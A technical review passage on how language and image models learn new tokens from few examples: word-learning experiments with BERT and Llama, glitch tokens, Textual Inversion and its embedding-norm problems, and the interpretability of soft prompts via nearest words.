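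BERT distinguished nouns from verbs 88% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but nouns from adverbs only 67% of the time. Training took an average of 51 passes over the two sentences with an unusually high learning rate, whereas a competent English speaker can tell that "blick" is a noun after hearing "I saw a blick" once. Kim and Smolensky chose when to stop training by checking performance on a separate set of gap sentences.

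BERT can do all this without learning what "blick" means. Misra and Kim (2023) showed this directly in *Abstraction via exemplars?*. They reduced BERT's embeddings to two dimensions, found the areas where familiar nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs lie, picked random points in each area and converted them back into full embeddings. These "words" had never occurred in any sentence, but BERT still scored between 70% (adjectives against verbs) and 93% (adjectives against adverbs) with them on Kim and Smolensky's test. So a vector only has to lie in the noun region for the model to treat it as a noun, even if it encodes the wrong meaning or none.

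French gender is a cleaner test, because a noun's gender usually has little to do with its meaning. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, built new nouns by averaging the vectors of two similar words of opposite gender, such as *bague* (ring, feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine). They made a single training update on one to ten sentences. After one or two examples of a noun with *le* or *la*, two small models could usually choose the matching form of an adjective, though the training sentences contained no agreement of that kind. Both models still leaned towards the masculine after ten examples, and 25 native French speakers showed the same bias in a similar experiment.

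Some of what a model appears to learn about a new word can be stored in a different word's embedding. Sukumaran and colleagues allowed the update to change the whole embedding table, and in the transformer it also changed the vector for *le*, even when *le* did not occur in the training sentences.

### Networks that practise learning words

The methods described so far learn each word from scratch. Another approach is to train a network on thousands of words so that it gets good at learning new ones.

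Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024), in *CoLLEGe*, trained a network to produce an embedding for an unknown word from a few sentences containing it. A frozen language model, RoBERTa, first processes each sentence with the new word blanked out. A trainable layer transforms RoBERTa's output, and the network averages the result over positions and sentences. Two linear maps then turn the average into the word's input and output embeddings for a second frozen model, LLaMA-2 7B. Training adjusts the network to reduce LLaMA-2's error in predicting a different passage that uses the same word.

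Early versions of the network produced embeddings with a much larger norm than ordinary ones. Teehan and colleagues suspected this happened because every training passage contained the new word, so training never showed the network when the word should not appear. They added passages without the word, and also trained the network to make LLaMA-2's outputs with the generated embedding resemble its outputs with the real word.

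Their hardest test used 44 fill-in-the-blank questions from a preparation book for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. They replaced every answer choice with a new token, so the model knew the choices only through example sentences.

| Method | One example sentence per word | Four example sentences per word |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| One or two steps of gradient descent on the new embedding | 6.8% | 6.8% |
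| Averaging | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Example sentences in the prompt | 13.9% | 21.8% |
| CoLLEGe | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| Real words instead of new tokens | 75% | 75% |

Developers normally train a learned token by gradient descent, but its poor result here is weak evidence about training on hundreds of examples. Teehan and colleagues used at most two steps on a few sentences, because more steps made the results worse. The scores in the prompting row may also be unfairly low, because the new tokens had random embeddings, which might have confused the model more than an invented word in ordinary letters would.

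In a test on internet slang, the model was given example tweets for four terms and had to match a definition to the right set. CoLLEGe scored 49% with one tweet per term and 60% with four, compared with 41% and 54% for prompting. Topic can help a lot in this test because the four terms come from different conversations. It can help less on the GRE questions, where all the choices are candidates for the same blank, and CoLLEGe's score on those questions remains far below the score for real words.

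The definitions that LLaMA-2 wrote from CoLLEGe's embeddings are more revealing than the scores. Given a sentence about a creaking attic door, it correctly defined "willies" as a feeling of unease caused by anxiety or fear. Given a sentence about someone in a newsroom who transcribes reporters' notes, it defined "copyist" as a person who writes or edits for a newspaper. Teehan and colleagues consider this definition fairly precise, but a copyist makes copies. The embedding seems to have captured the newsroom setting but not the job itself. They acknowledge that the embeddings sometimes miss precise details and capture only the general meaning.

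In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replace every unfamiliar word with the same placeholder token instead of giving each word its own embedding. In their method, Minnow, each training sequence consists of five sentences that use one word, with the placeholder in its place, and the model learns to predict each sentence from the ones before it. The next sequence uses the same placeholder for another word, so the placeholder's embedding can't store any one word's meaning. The model has to work out the meaning from the prompt each time and hold it in its activations. When Wang and colleagues applied Minnow to Llama-3 8B, they trained only the embeddings of the placeholder and of a token that separates the sentences.

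The test used four new words at a time. Each word came with four example sentences, and the model had to decide which word a further sentence belonged to. Training raised accuracy from 78% to 87%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that the original Llama-3 still got 70% when they deleted the new word from every sentence. If one set of examples is about snowy mountains and another is about tax law, a further sentence about snow is easy to place without knowing that the missing word is "ski". Putting an invented word back in the gaps raised the model's score by only 8 points, to 78%. The test mostly measures topic matching, but without the deletion control, a reader would probably have taken 78% as good evidence of word learning.

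Wang and colleagues removed topic as a cue by using Kim and Smolensky's data, in which the training and test sentences have unrelated topics. The original Llama-3 scored 64% and the Minnow version scored 83%. The improvement is real, but it is only in identifying a new word's grammatical category.

What the model writes is again the best evidence of the sense it has learned. From one sentence about an antique watch that disappoints its seller, the Minnow version defined "swiz" as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic", though the word means a deception or trick. From one sentence about a greedy businessman who felt bound to behave ethically, it took "categorical imperative" to mean a promise or agreement. A person who didn't know the term might well guess the same, so some of the imprecision comes from the sentences rather than the model. The descriptions of a chimera made from an alligator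 and a rattlesnake are harder to excuse. Minnow gave it "a thick, black coat", and the original Llama-3 also made it furry, perhaps because one of the example sentences listed it with capybaras and jaguars.

### Puzzles that need the word's sense

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) prevents a model from using topic alone to find the right answer. It starts from contrast pairs, sentences that differ in one word, where changing that word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators. WinoDict replaces "feared" with an invented word, such as "plested", and supplies a dictionary definition. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, only the invented word can determine who "they" are.

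The benchmark has 496 such items from two older collections, Winograd and the harder WinoGrande. The best model tested was the largest version of Google's PaLM, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| What the sentence contains | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| The original word | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| An invented word and a synonym | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| An invented word and a definition | 78.6% | 68.5% |
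| A familiar word and a definition that changes its meaning | 75.6% | 60.4% |
| An invented word and no information | 52.0% | 51.9% |

The last row is the counterpart of Wang and colleagues' deletion test, and here the score falls to chance. Ten volunteers who got definitions scored 92% and 83%, well above PaLM.

A model can answer correctly after learning only part of a new word's meaning. To work out who plested violence, it only needs to know that plesting is a negative attitude, so a model that confused fear with disgust would pass. A model could also translate the definition back into "fear" and solve the original puzzle. Eisenschlos and colleagues checked for this with 20 items built on concepts that English has no single word for, such as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time. PaLM got 76%, close to its Winograd score, which suggests that it wasn't relying on translation,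 though 20 items are weak evidence.

The row for familiar words is relevant to initializing a learned token from an existing word. PaLM did worse when a real word was given a new definition than when the word was invented, apparently because the old meaning interfered. But PaLM's embeddings did not change in this experiment, and training might overwrite more of the old meaning than a definition in a prompt does.

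PaLM dates from 2022, so its gap to human performance can't be used to judge current models. More recent work has tested whole invented languages instead of single words. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of such languages to GPT-4o, Llama, OLMo and two settings of Qwen, without giving any examples of correct output. They chose rules that go against common patterns in ordinary text, so that a model relying on those patterns would tend to get them wrong. They collected 50 outputs per model for each rule.

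For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most of the models did. Some translations into an invented language matched the answer key exactly, which word association alone seems unlikely to produce. Performance varied a lot between models, however, and the base version of Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, showed weaker effects. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

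These results suggest that language models can learn more about a new word than its topic. When the prompt contains an explicit description, a model can use quite specific parts of it. A learned token is more limited because everything it carries has to fit into one embedding. The results therefore don't show what a token would learn from training on definitions in a frozen model.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

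In the most extreme cases, the model had almost no examples of a vocabulary item. Such items exist because developers usually build the tokenizer first, on different text from the text that later trains the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes this mismatch as the cause of "glitch tokens", strings that make a model behave erratically. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

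Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced some under-trained tokens to very small sources. A single file of solutions to a Wordle game gave the StarCoder2 tokenizer several tokens for Swiss German words. Models that reuse another model's tokenizer have more of these under-trained tokens. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but had different training data, and it had 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 49 and 67 in two versions of GPT-2.

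In most models the input table is separate from the output table, and training changes a token's input row only when the token occurs in the text. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. The row of a token that never occurs then drifts towards zero, while without weight decay it keeps its starting values. Land and Bartolo could therefore find candidate undertrained tokens by looking for rows with a small embedding norm. In OLMo, whose training data are public, the norm tracked token frequency across the whole range.

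They confirmed the candidates by asking the model to repeat them, using prompts where it would almost certainly repeat any normal token. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary failed this test. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o misread many such tokens. Some then could not distinguish the string they had received from the wrong one they had produced, and others repeated themselves endlessly.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that glitch tokens still occur in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also tested ten open models, which on average failed at least one of three tasks for 15% of their vocabulary: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. This standard is much looser than Land and Bartolo's. For between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens, the models failed only at counting, which a model can easily get wrong for a word it understands.

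They left the model and its embeddings unchanged and replaced each bad token with a sequence of well-trained tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85% of the failures. The model could evidently already handle those strings, and the meaning was missing from the single embedding row meant to represent each one.

A bad embedding row can produce a coherent but wrong answer instead of gibberish. Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fort awesome", and it described an icon library. When they removed the space to make "fortawesome", a single glitch token, the model described a game about building forts.

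## Textual Inversion: learning a word from a few pictures

A user can see some of what a learned token means in an image model by putting the token in a prompt and looking at the picture. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion, the original method for making such tokens. The method is for people who want pictures of one particular thing, such as their own cat, that no existing word singles out. It uses three to five photographs to train one embedding in a frozen model.

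### How a prompt guides a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. To train one, engineers compress each picture into a smaller array of numbers $z$ and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ sets how much noise is mixed in, with $\bar\alpha_t$ falling from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). A denoising network receives $z_t$ and predicts the noise in it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and converts the result back into an image.

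A text encoder, which is a transformer, turns the prompt's tokens into a series of vectors. The denoising network uses these vectors at every step, so the words "a cat on a beach" steer its predictions towards cats and beaches. Textual Inversion adds its new embedding to the encoder's table of token embeddings.

Gal and colleagues used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and a BERT text encoder. Later studies mostly use Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder comes from CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained to give similar vectors to a picture and its caption.

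### Training one word

Suppose the photographs show a particular red teapot. The new word, *S*, starts as a copy of a broad word, here "teapot". At each training step, the program picks one of the photographs, adds a random amount of noise and draws a caption from a fixed list of templates, such as "a photo of a *S*" or "a rendition of the *S*". The frozen model predicts the noise, and the program adjusts the embedding of *S* to reduce the error:

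$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,c_\theta(y)\big)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the caption, $c_\theta$ is the text encoder, which uses $v$ as the embedding of *S*, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoising network. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two graphics processors.

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* that the gradients for the new embedding nearly vanish when the input has almost no noise or is almost all noise. With almost no noise, the network's best guess of the noise is close to zero whatever the caption, and with almost pure noise, the network can simply return its input. Training therefore shapes the new embedding mainly at low-to-middle noise levels, where the caption can still improve the prediction.

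The templates also influence the kind of meaning that *S* acquires. To teach a style instead of an object, Gal and colleagues collected pictures in that style and changed the captions to "A painting in the style of *S*". The photo templates include both "a photo of a clean *S*" and "a photo of a dirty *S*", and the program may pair either with the same picture, whether or not the adjective fits. An embedding that makes the model ignore such adjectives could therefore lower the loss, although users want the model to follow adjectives applied to *S*.

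### Likeness against editability

Gal and colleagues scored each learned word on likeness and editability. For likeness, they generated 64 pictures from "A photo of *S*" and measured their average CLIP similarity to the training photographs. For editability, they used prompts that changed the background ("on the moon"), the style ("An oil painting of *S*") or the composition ("Elmo holding a *S*"), and measured how well the pictures matched the prompt with *S* left out. A picture of an empty moon could score well on editability, so the two scores need to be read together.

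A single learned word captured the object's likeness about as well as randomly chosen training photographs did. Using two or three learned words gave a similar likeness but made the object considerably harder to edit. Penalizing the distance between the new embedding and that of an existing word like "cat" made editing easier but lost details of the object. Lowering the learning rate had much the same effect.

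These results lie along a trade-off curve. The farther an embedding is from those of ordinary words, the better it reproduces the object, but the worse it combines with the rest of the prompt. A user study with 600 responses on likeness and 600 on prompt-following found a similar pattern.

More photographs did not solve the problem. Gal and colleagues varied the number from one to 25 for one object, a headless sculpture, and found that about five worked best. Larger sets moved the embedding further from ordinary words and made it harder to edit, with little gain in likeness. This is only one object, but it suggests that extra examples do not always make a word's meaning more precise.

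The learned words captured something that descriptions miss. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe each object in up to 30 words, well enough for an artist to recreate it. Pictures generated from the learned word looked more like the object than pictures generated from these descriptions, and they followed the rest of the prompt more closely.

However, a model that copied its training photographs would get an excellent likeness score. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) showed this problem in *Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation* using DreamBooth, a related method that trains the model's weights. The generated pictures' likeness to the training photographs hardly changed even after the model had fully overfitted. Likeness to separate photographs of the same subject was more informative, since it correlated better with how well the pictures followed the prompt. Li and colleagues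 therefore built a collection of 20 subjects, with five photographs of each for training and ten for testing.

### What the word absorbs besides the object

The loss doesn't distinguish between the teapot and anything else in the photographs. As a simplified case, suppose one number $s$ in the embedding controls how strongly a beach appears. Let $a_i$ be the correct value for photograph $i$, which is 1 if it shows a beach and 0 if it doesn't. The loss $\sum_i (s-a_i)^2$ is smallest when $s$ is the average of the $a_i$. If one photograph in five shows a beach, $s$ becomes 0.2. If every photograph does, $s$ becomes 1, and the beach is as much a part of the word's meaning as the teapot.

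Styborski and colleagues found some evidence that training favours what the photographs share. They replaced the new word's embedding with random ones from the vocabulary and mapped where in the picture the noise prediction changed. The changes were concentrated on the object even before training, and more clearly afterwards. In their example, though, the prompt also mentions the grass-covered field behind the object, which leaves less of the background for the new word to represent.

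The 2023 paper *Decoupled Textual Embeddings for Customized Image Generation* says that with so few examples, the learned embedding "inevitably contains subject-unrelated information", including the background and the subject's pose and position.

These findings are compatible because the object can dominate the embedding while the background still contributes enough to interfere with a new scene. Absorption is also sometimes useful. Gal and colleagues trained a new word for "doctor" on a small, deliberately diverse set of pictures, and it produced images of doctors who were more varied in perceived gender and ethnicity than the ordinary word did.

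As a remedy, Gal and colleagues tried giving the background its own word. They used captions of the form "A photo of *S* with *S*ᵢ", where *S*ᵢ is a separate learned word for each photograph. They hoped that *S* would capture what the photographs share and *S*ᵢ the rest, but none of the additions they tried improved on the plain method overall.

The beach example shows why extra words may not be enough. If photograph $i$ has its own number $b_i$, the only requirement is that $s+b_i=a_i$. Any value of $s$ can satisfy this, because each $b_i$ can be set to $a_i-s$. Something else has to determine which part of the picture each word represents.

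Li and colleagues use masks for this, with segmentation software marking which pixels belong to the subject. They train the subject's word only on errors inside the mask, and a background word, which they call an attractor, only on errors outside it. They also train on the whole picture with a caption containing both words, and add a loss term that pushes the two embeddings apart. This improved likeness and prompt-following for Textual Inversion and for NeTI, a more elaborate successor. When they prompted the model with an attractor alone, it produced the general character of the background.

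*Decoupled Textual Embeddings for Customized Image Generation* instead separates the subject from its pose and background in the caption, as in "Photo of a [V] class with [P] pose/view in [B] background". Each photograph has its own pose and background embeddings, and all the photographs share one subject embedding. *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025), a survey, describes such extra embeddings as a way to control pose and context more flexibly.

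Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2023), in *Viewpoint Textual Inversion*, show that a token can represent a viewpoint, which no mask can isolate because it affects every pixel of the object. They trained a small network that takes a camera position and produces an embedding, which goes at the start of a prompt for a frozen Stable Diffusion model. After training on six photographs of one scene, the network could produce tokens for camera positions between those in the photographs, and the model drew the scene from the new angles. For positions outside that range, the scene looked right but the angle was wrong.

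These view tokens had encoded the scene as well as the angle, so they did not work for other scenes. Burgess and colleagues then trained one network on 88 scenes photographed from the same set of camera positions, with a separate token for each scene. With the resulting view tokens, the model could show new objects, such as a brown teddy bear, from different angles, but the backgrounds still resembled those in the training set. These tokens have an advantage over an ordinary learned word because their embeddings vary with the timestep and the layer of the denoising network. Even so, the result suggests that a word learned from five front views of a teapot could also encode the angle.

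Style and other abstract properties are also hard to separate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their masks can't isolate a style. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023) trains separate tokens for the colour, object, layout and style of one picture. Earlier methods used different embeddings for different layers or different denoising stages, but neither approach separates all four properties. Layout and object depend on the same layers, as do colour and style, and colour, layout and object depend on the same stages. The 2023 method therefore assigns its tokens by both layer and stage.

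*Lego* (2023) reports that Textual Inversion could not learn "closed eyes" from pictures of several different subjects without also picking up the subjects' appearance. One would recommend varying the subject to isolate a property like this, but here it was not enough.

### Why a long embedding ignores its context

A learned token may add an unrequested beach because it has absorbed background from its training pictures. It may also make the model leave out something the prompt asks for, which absorbed background doesn't explain. In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) give the example of "A painting of <dog> wearing a santa hat", where <dog> is a learned token and the model may draw the dog but omit the hat. They attribute such failures to the norm of the learned embedding, which is often above 20, compared with about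 0.4 for ordinary words in the encoder they studied.

Length seems to matter little to the meaning of an ordinary word. By cosine similarity, which ignores length, the nearest tokens to "apple" are "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". By straight-line distance, which depends on length as well, they are strings such as "altrin" and "heartnews". But length affects how the encoder processes a word. Each block of the encoders in question computes

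$$x^{(\ell+1)}=x^{(\ell)}+F_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x^{(\ell)})\big)$$

The block first rescales a copy of the vector to a standard length (Norm). It then computes an update from the rescaled copies at all positions ($F_\ell$) and adds it to the original vector, which has not been rescaled.

A large norm first causes a loss of position information. In a CLIP encoder, the initial vector is $x^{(0)}=m\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{p}$, where $m$ is the embedding norm, $\mathbf{v}$ its direction and $\mathbf{p}$ a vector that marks the word's place in the prompt. Because Norm ignores overall length, the first block receives

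$$\mathrm{Norm}(m\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{p})=\mathrm{Norm}\!\left(\mathbf{v}+\frac{\mathbf{p}}{m}\right)$$

so the influence of $\mathbf{p}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. If $\mathbf{p}$ has length 0.1, say, it is a quarter as long as the word's own part at a norm of 0.4, and one two-hundredth as long at a norm of 20. Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a token's position from the normalised vector. It was always right for ordinary tokens and almost always wrong for tokens from Textual Inversion.

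The other effect is on how far the surrounding words can change the vector. However long $x^{(\ell)}$ is, the update comes from a copy of standard length, so its size has some maximum $B_\ell$. Adding an update of limited size to a very long vector barely changes its direction. In a single block, the vector can turn by at most

$$\arcsin\!\left(\frac{B_\ell}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert}\right)\;\le\;\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{B_\ell}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

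provided that $B_\ell$ is smaller than the vector's length. Earlier updates can shorten the vector by no more than their own total size. Adding up the turns over all blocks, with $S$ as the sum of the $B_\ell$, gives a bound on the overall change of direction:

$$\angle\big(x^{(0)},x^{(L)}\big)\;\le\;\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{S}{\lVert x^{(0)}\rVert-S}\qquad\text{if }\lVert x^{(0)}\rVert>S$$

Suppose the updates total at most 10. For a vector that starts with a norm of 30, the bound is $\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{10}{20}$, or 45 degrees. For a starting norm of 110, it is $\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{10}{100}$, or 9 degrees.

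A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Together, the updates can move the vector at most 10 from its starting point, so the angle is at most $\arcsin(10/30)$, about 19 degrees, in the first case and about 5 degrees in the second. Both limits approach zero as the norm grows.

In encoders, Kim and colleagues measured an average turn per block of 21.3 degrees for Textual Inversion tokens and 33.5 degrees for tokens whose norm they had kept ordinary. The difference is in the predicted direction, but 21 degrees per block is still a substantial turn. Turning a vector of length 20 that far takes an update of length at least 20 × sin 21.3°, or about 7. The lengths of a few such updates add up to more than 20, so the condition for the bound probably fails for many real learned words. The measurements are therefore better evidence of the effect's size than the bound, which shows its direction.

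The account explains why "santa hat" has little influence on the vector for the dog. It's less clear why the hat should disappear from the picture, since "hat" has its own vector with an ordinary norm, and the other positions receive only a rescaled copy of the dog's vector. The formulas also don't explain why training lengthens the embedding. The randomly paired captions may contribute, because a vector that changes little with context will give similar results whether the caption contains "clean" or "dirty".

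### Training only the direction

Kim and colleagues tried shortening the learned embeddings after training, rescaling them to the average norm of the vocabulary in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The model followed prompts better, but likeness to the pictured object fell by more than half. The learned meaning depended on the vector's length as well as its direction, because training had fitted the two together.

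Their method, Directional Textual Inversion, therefore fixes the norm before training starts. It writes the embedding as $m^{*}\mathbf{v}$, where $m^{*}$ is the average norm of the vocabulary and $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1, and trains only $\mathbf{v}$. At each step, the algorithm removes the part of the gradient $g$ that points along $\mathbf{v}$, since that part would only change the length. It then takes a step of size $\eta$ and rescales the result to length 1:

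$$\mathbf{v}\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\mathbf{v}-\eta g}{\lVert\mathbf{v}-\eta g\rVert}$$

The loss also has a term, $-\kappa\,\mu\cdot\mathbf{v}$, which pulls the embedding towards the direction $\mu$ of an ordinary word such as "dog". The constant $\kappa$ sets the strength of the pull.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on SDXL and on two sizes of SANA 1.5, a newer model whose text encoder is based on the language model Gemma. Each cell gives likeness first and prompt-following second, both measured by other networks' similarity scores:

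| Model | Textual Inversion | Rescaled after training | Directional Textual Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.561 / 0.292 | 0.243 / 0.466 | 0.450 / 0.522 |
| SANA 1.5, 1.6 billion parameters | 0.480 / 0.621 | 0.253 / 0.655 | 0.479 / 0.744 |
| SANA 1.5, 4.8 billion parameters | 0.446 / 0.646 | 0.287 / 0.548 | 0.452 / 0.757 |

On both SANA models, prompt-following improved with no real loss of likeness. On SDXL, some of the improvement came from moving along the trade-off curve that Gal and colleagues had found. With the norm fixed but no pull towards an ordinary word, SDXL scored 0.507 for likeness and 0.436 for prompt-following. The standard pull changed these scores to 0.450 and 0.522, and a pull five times as strong changed them to 0.278 and 0.688. Fixing the norm accounts for more than half of the gain in prompt-following, and the rest came from the pull, which reduced likeness.

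People saw less of a sacrifice than the scores suggest. In a survey with 96 valid responses, participants compared pictures from Directional Textual Inversion, ordinary Textual Inversion and CrossInit. They chose the directional method most often for both prompt-following and likeness.

Even with a fixed norm, the choice of reference word still matters. The word sets both the starting point and the direction of the pull. Replacing the standard category name with one or two words that a vision-language model generated from the photographs raised likeness on SDXL from 0.450 to 0.520 but lowered prompt-following from 0.522 to 0.391.

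The directional method can also blend two learned words. Moving gradually from the direction learned for a dog to the one learned for a teapot produced a smooth series of hybrids. Ordinary Textual Inversion did not, even when Kim and colleagues rescaled its embeddings first. Researchers who train new words for language models have seen the same growth in norm, and some add a penalty to limit it.

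### Learned words that combine badly in CLIP

Two other studies of CLIP encoders found the same pattern. In *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (Perera, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the learned embeddings had norms more than 50 times those of ordinary attribute words such as "blue" or "ceramic". This agrees well with the figures of 20 and 0.4, a ratio of 50. The learned embeddings also pointed in quite different directions from those of the ordinary words. The model drew nearly the same picture when prompted for a learned teapot on a beach and then in a sink.

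To measure this, Perera and colleagues used CLIP to check whether each generated picture matched the right object and the right one of ten contexts:

| Method | Right object | Right context |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.166 | 0.100 |
| Textual Inversion with a BERT encoder | 0.621 | 0.743 |
| Textual Inversion with a CLIP encoder | 0.975 | 0.118 |
| Perera and colleagues' method | 0.942 | 0.456 |

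With CLIP, the object was almost always right, but the context was right barely more often than by chance. This may be partly because Perera and colleagues trained ten vectors per concept instead of one, and Gal and colleagues had found that extra vectors hurt editability. Given the difference between the encoders, Gal and colleagues' results with BERT may not carry over to later models.

Perera and colleagues' method restricts the embedding to the directions spanned by attribute words that suit the category, such as "red" and "ceramic" for a teapot. It also trains the word to distinguish the photographs from generated pictures of ordinary teapots. Together these changes brought the embedding's norm back into the range of ordinary words.

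In *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion*, Baldrati, Agnolucci and colleagues (2023) encountered the problem in image search rather than image generation. Their queries combine a picture with a sentence describing what should change, such as "is playing with a red ball". They turn the picture into a learned word by matching the picture's CLIP vector, then insert the word into the sentence. Matching alone pushed the word into sparse regions of the embedding space, where it combined poorly with other words.

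On one benchmark, the right picture ranked first for 19.3% of queries. Pulling the learned word towards the correct category name raised this to 21.6%, and doing so inside longer sentences written by a language model raised it to 23.5%. But pulling it towards a random word gave 21.1%, so much of the first improvement seems to come from keeping the embedding among ordinary words, whatever those words mean.

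### Drawing an object without recognising it

A good likeness is evidence about behaviour, the first of the four senses of meaning. The embedding and the frozen model together hold enough information to draw the object, often in more detail than a written description provides. The new word can also draw on some of what the model has learned about the object's category. After Gal and colleagues trained a word on pictures of a bowl, the model could draw the bowl with food in it.

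Perera and colleagues tested whether CLIP, given the learned word, could recognize the particular object by scoring photographs of it above photographs of other things in the same category. They measured how often CLIP ranked a random pair correctly, so guessing would score 50%. Words from Textual Inversion averaged 59% over five objects, with a standard deviation of 42 points, so the result depended heavily on the object. The model could draw the teapot from such a word, but CLIP could not reliably use the word to tell that teapot from others.

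Conversely, words trained only for recognition scored 100% on this test, but Perera and colleagues report that they don't produce meaningful pictures. Gal and colleagues describe a similar failure in PALAVRA, an earlier method that trains a word to tell one object from others. To distinguish a mug, the word may only need to store that it is black and white with text-like marks, which is too little to draw it from. When Perera and colleagues trained for both tasks at once, recognition reached 99% and the pictures stayed nearly as faithful.

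Likeness is also weak evidence of which features shared by the photographs have become part of the word's meaning. Perera and colleagues suggest checking generated pictures for features that became part of it by accident. This works best with prompts that separate the features, such as the teapot on the moon, seen from behind, or painted purple.

Even then, a failure can be hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues list colour changes among the cases where their own method still fails. If a prompt for a purple teapot still produces a red one, redness may be part of the learned token's meaning, or the token's embedding may combine badly with "purple". Trying the same prompt with the ordinary word "teapot" would at least show whether the model can make a purple teapot.

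## Soft prompts whose nearest words do not describe them

A vector trained for a language model has as many numbers as an ordinary word's embedding, so the obvious way to interpret it, without generated pictures to look at, is to find the words closest to it. A program computes the cosine between the vector and every row of the embedding table and lists the highest-scoring words. Researchers have mostly tried this on soft prompts rather than on learned tokens.

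Lester and colleagues found that the five words nearest to a trained vector tended to be closely related, such as "Technology", "technologies" and "technological", or "entirely", "completely" and "100%". Random vectors did not have such neighbours. Some of the related words also fitted the task. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, often had neighbours like "science" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science.

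The names of the possible answers were also among the nearest words. If a vector started as a copy of an answer name, that name may simply have remained its closest word after training. But answer names also appeared near vectors that started from random numbers, which the starting point can't explain.

However, the nearest words, read in order, did not form an instruction or even a sentence. Lester and colleagues also did not test whether the words near a vector were related to its effect on the model.

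### Pulling a prompt towards an unrelated text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested the method by trying to make it give a wrong answer. They trained soft prompts to do a task while pulling them towards a text that had nothing to do with it:

$$\min_{p}\;\ell(p)+\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert p_i-e(w_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the ordinary task loss for the prompt $p$, $p_i$ is its $i$-th vector, $e(w_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token of the chosen text, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The constant $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the pull.

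They used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were sentences from a large text collection. Each prompt started as an exact copy of its text's embeddings. For comparison, they trained another prompt from the same start without the pull. The model was a frozen GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. To read a trained prompt, they replaced each vector with its nearest word and scored the overlap with the chosen text, where 100% meant a complete match.

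| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| Topic of a news item (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Kind of answer a question calls for (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

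On every task except TREC, the overlap was at least 94% and accuracy fell by no more than 2% of its original value. For a text of average length, 94% overlap means about one wrong word. One prompt for grading film reviews read, word for word, as a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range.

Khashabi and colleagues also pulled prompts towards correct descriptions of the tasks. This lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for the unrelated texts, so prompts worked no better when they read as descriptions of their tasks than when they read as unrelated text.

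The mismatched words were sometimes more informative than the rest. In another prompt for grading film reviews, the phrase "passive sheep" had become "terrible sheep", and accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 51.2% for a prompt that matched the text completely. "Terrible" is an obvious label for a bad film, so this may be the same effect that Lester and colleagues found with answer names.

### Many vectors, one nearest word

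The theoretical argument starts from the fact that each word is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. Suppose the word closest to "honest" in the embedding table is at distance $d$ from it. Any vector less than $d/2$ from "honest" is more than $d-d/2=d/2$ from every other word, so "honest" is the nearest word to every vector in the ball of radius $d/2$ around it.

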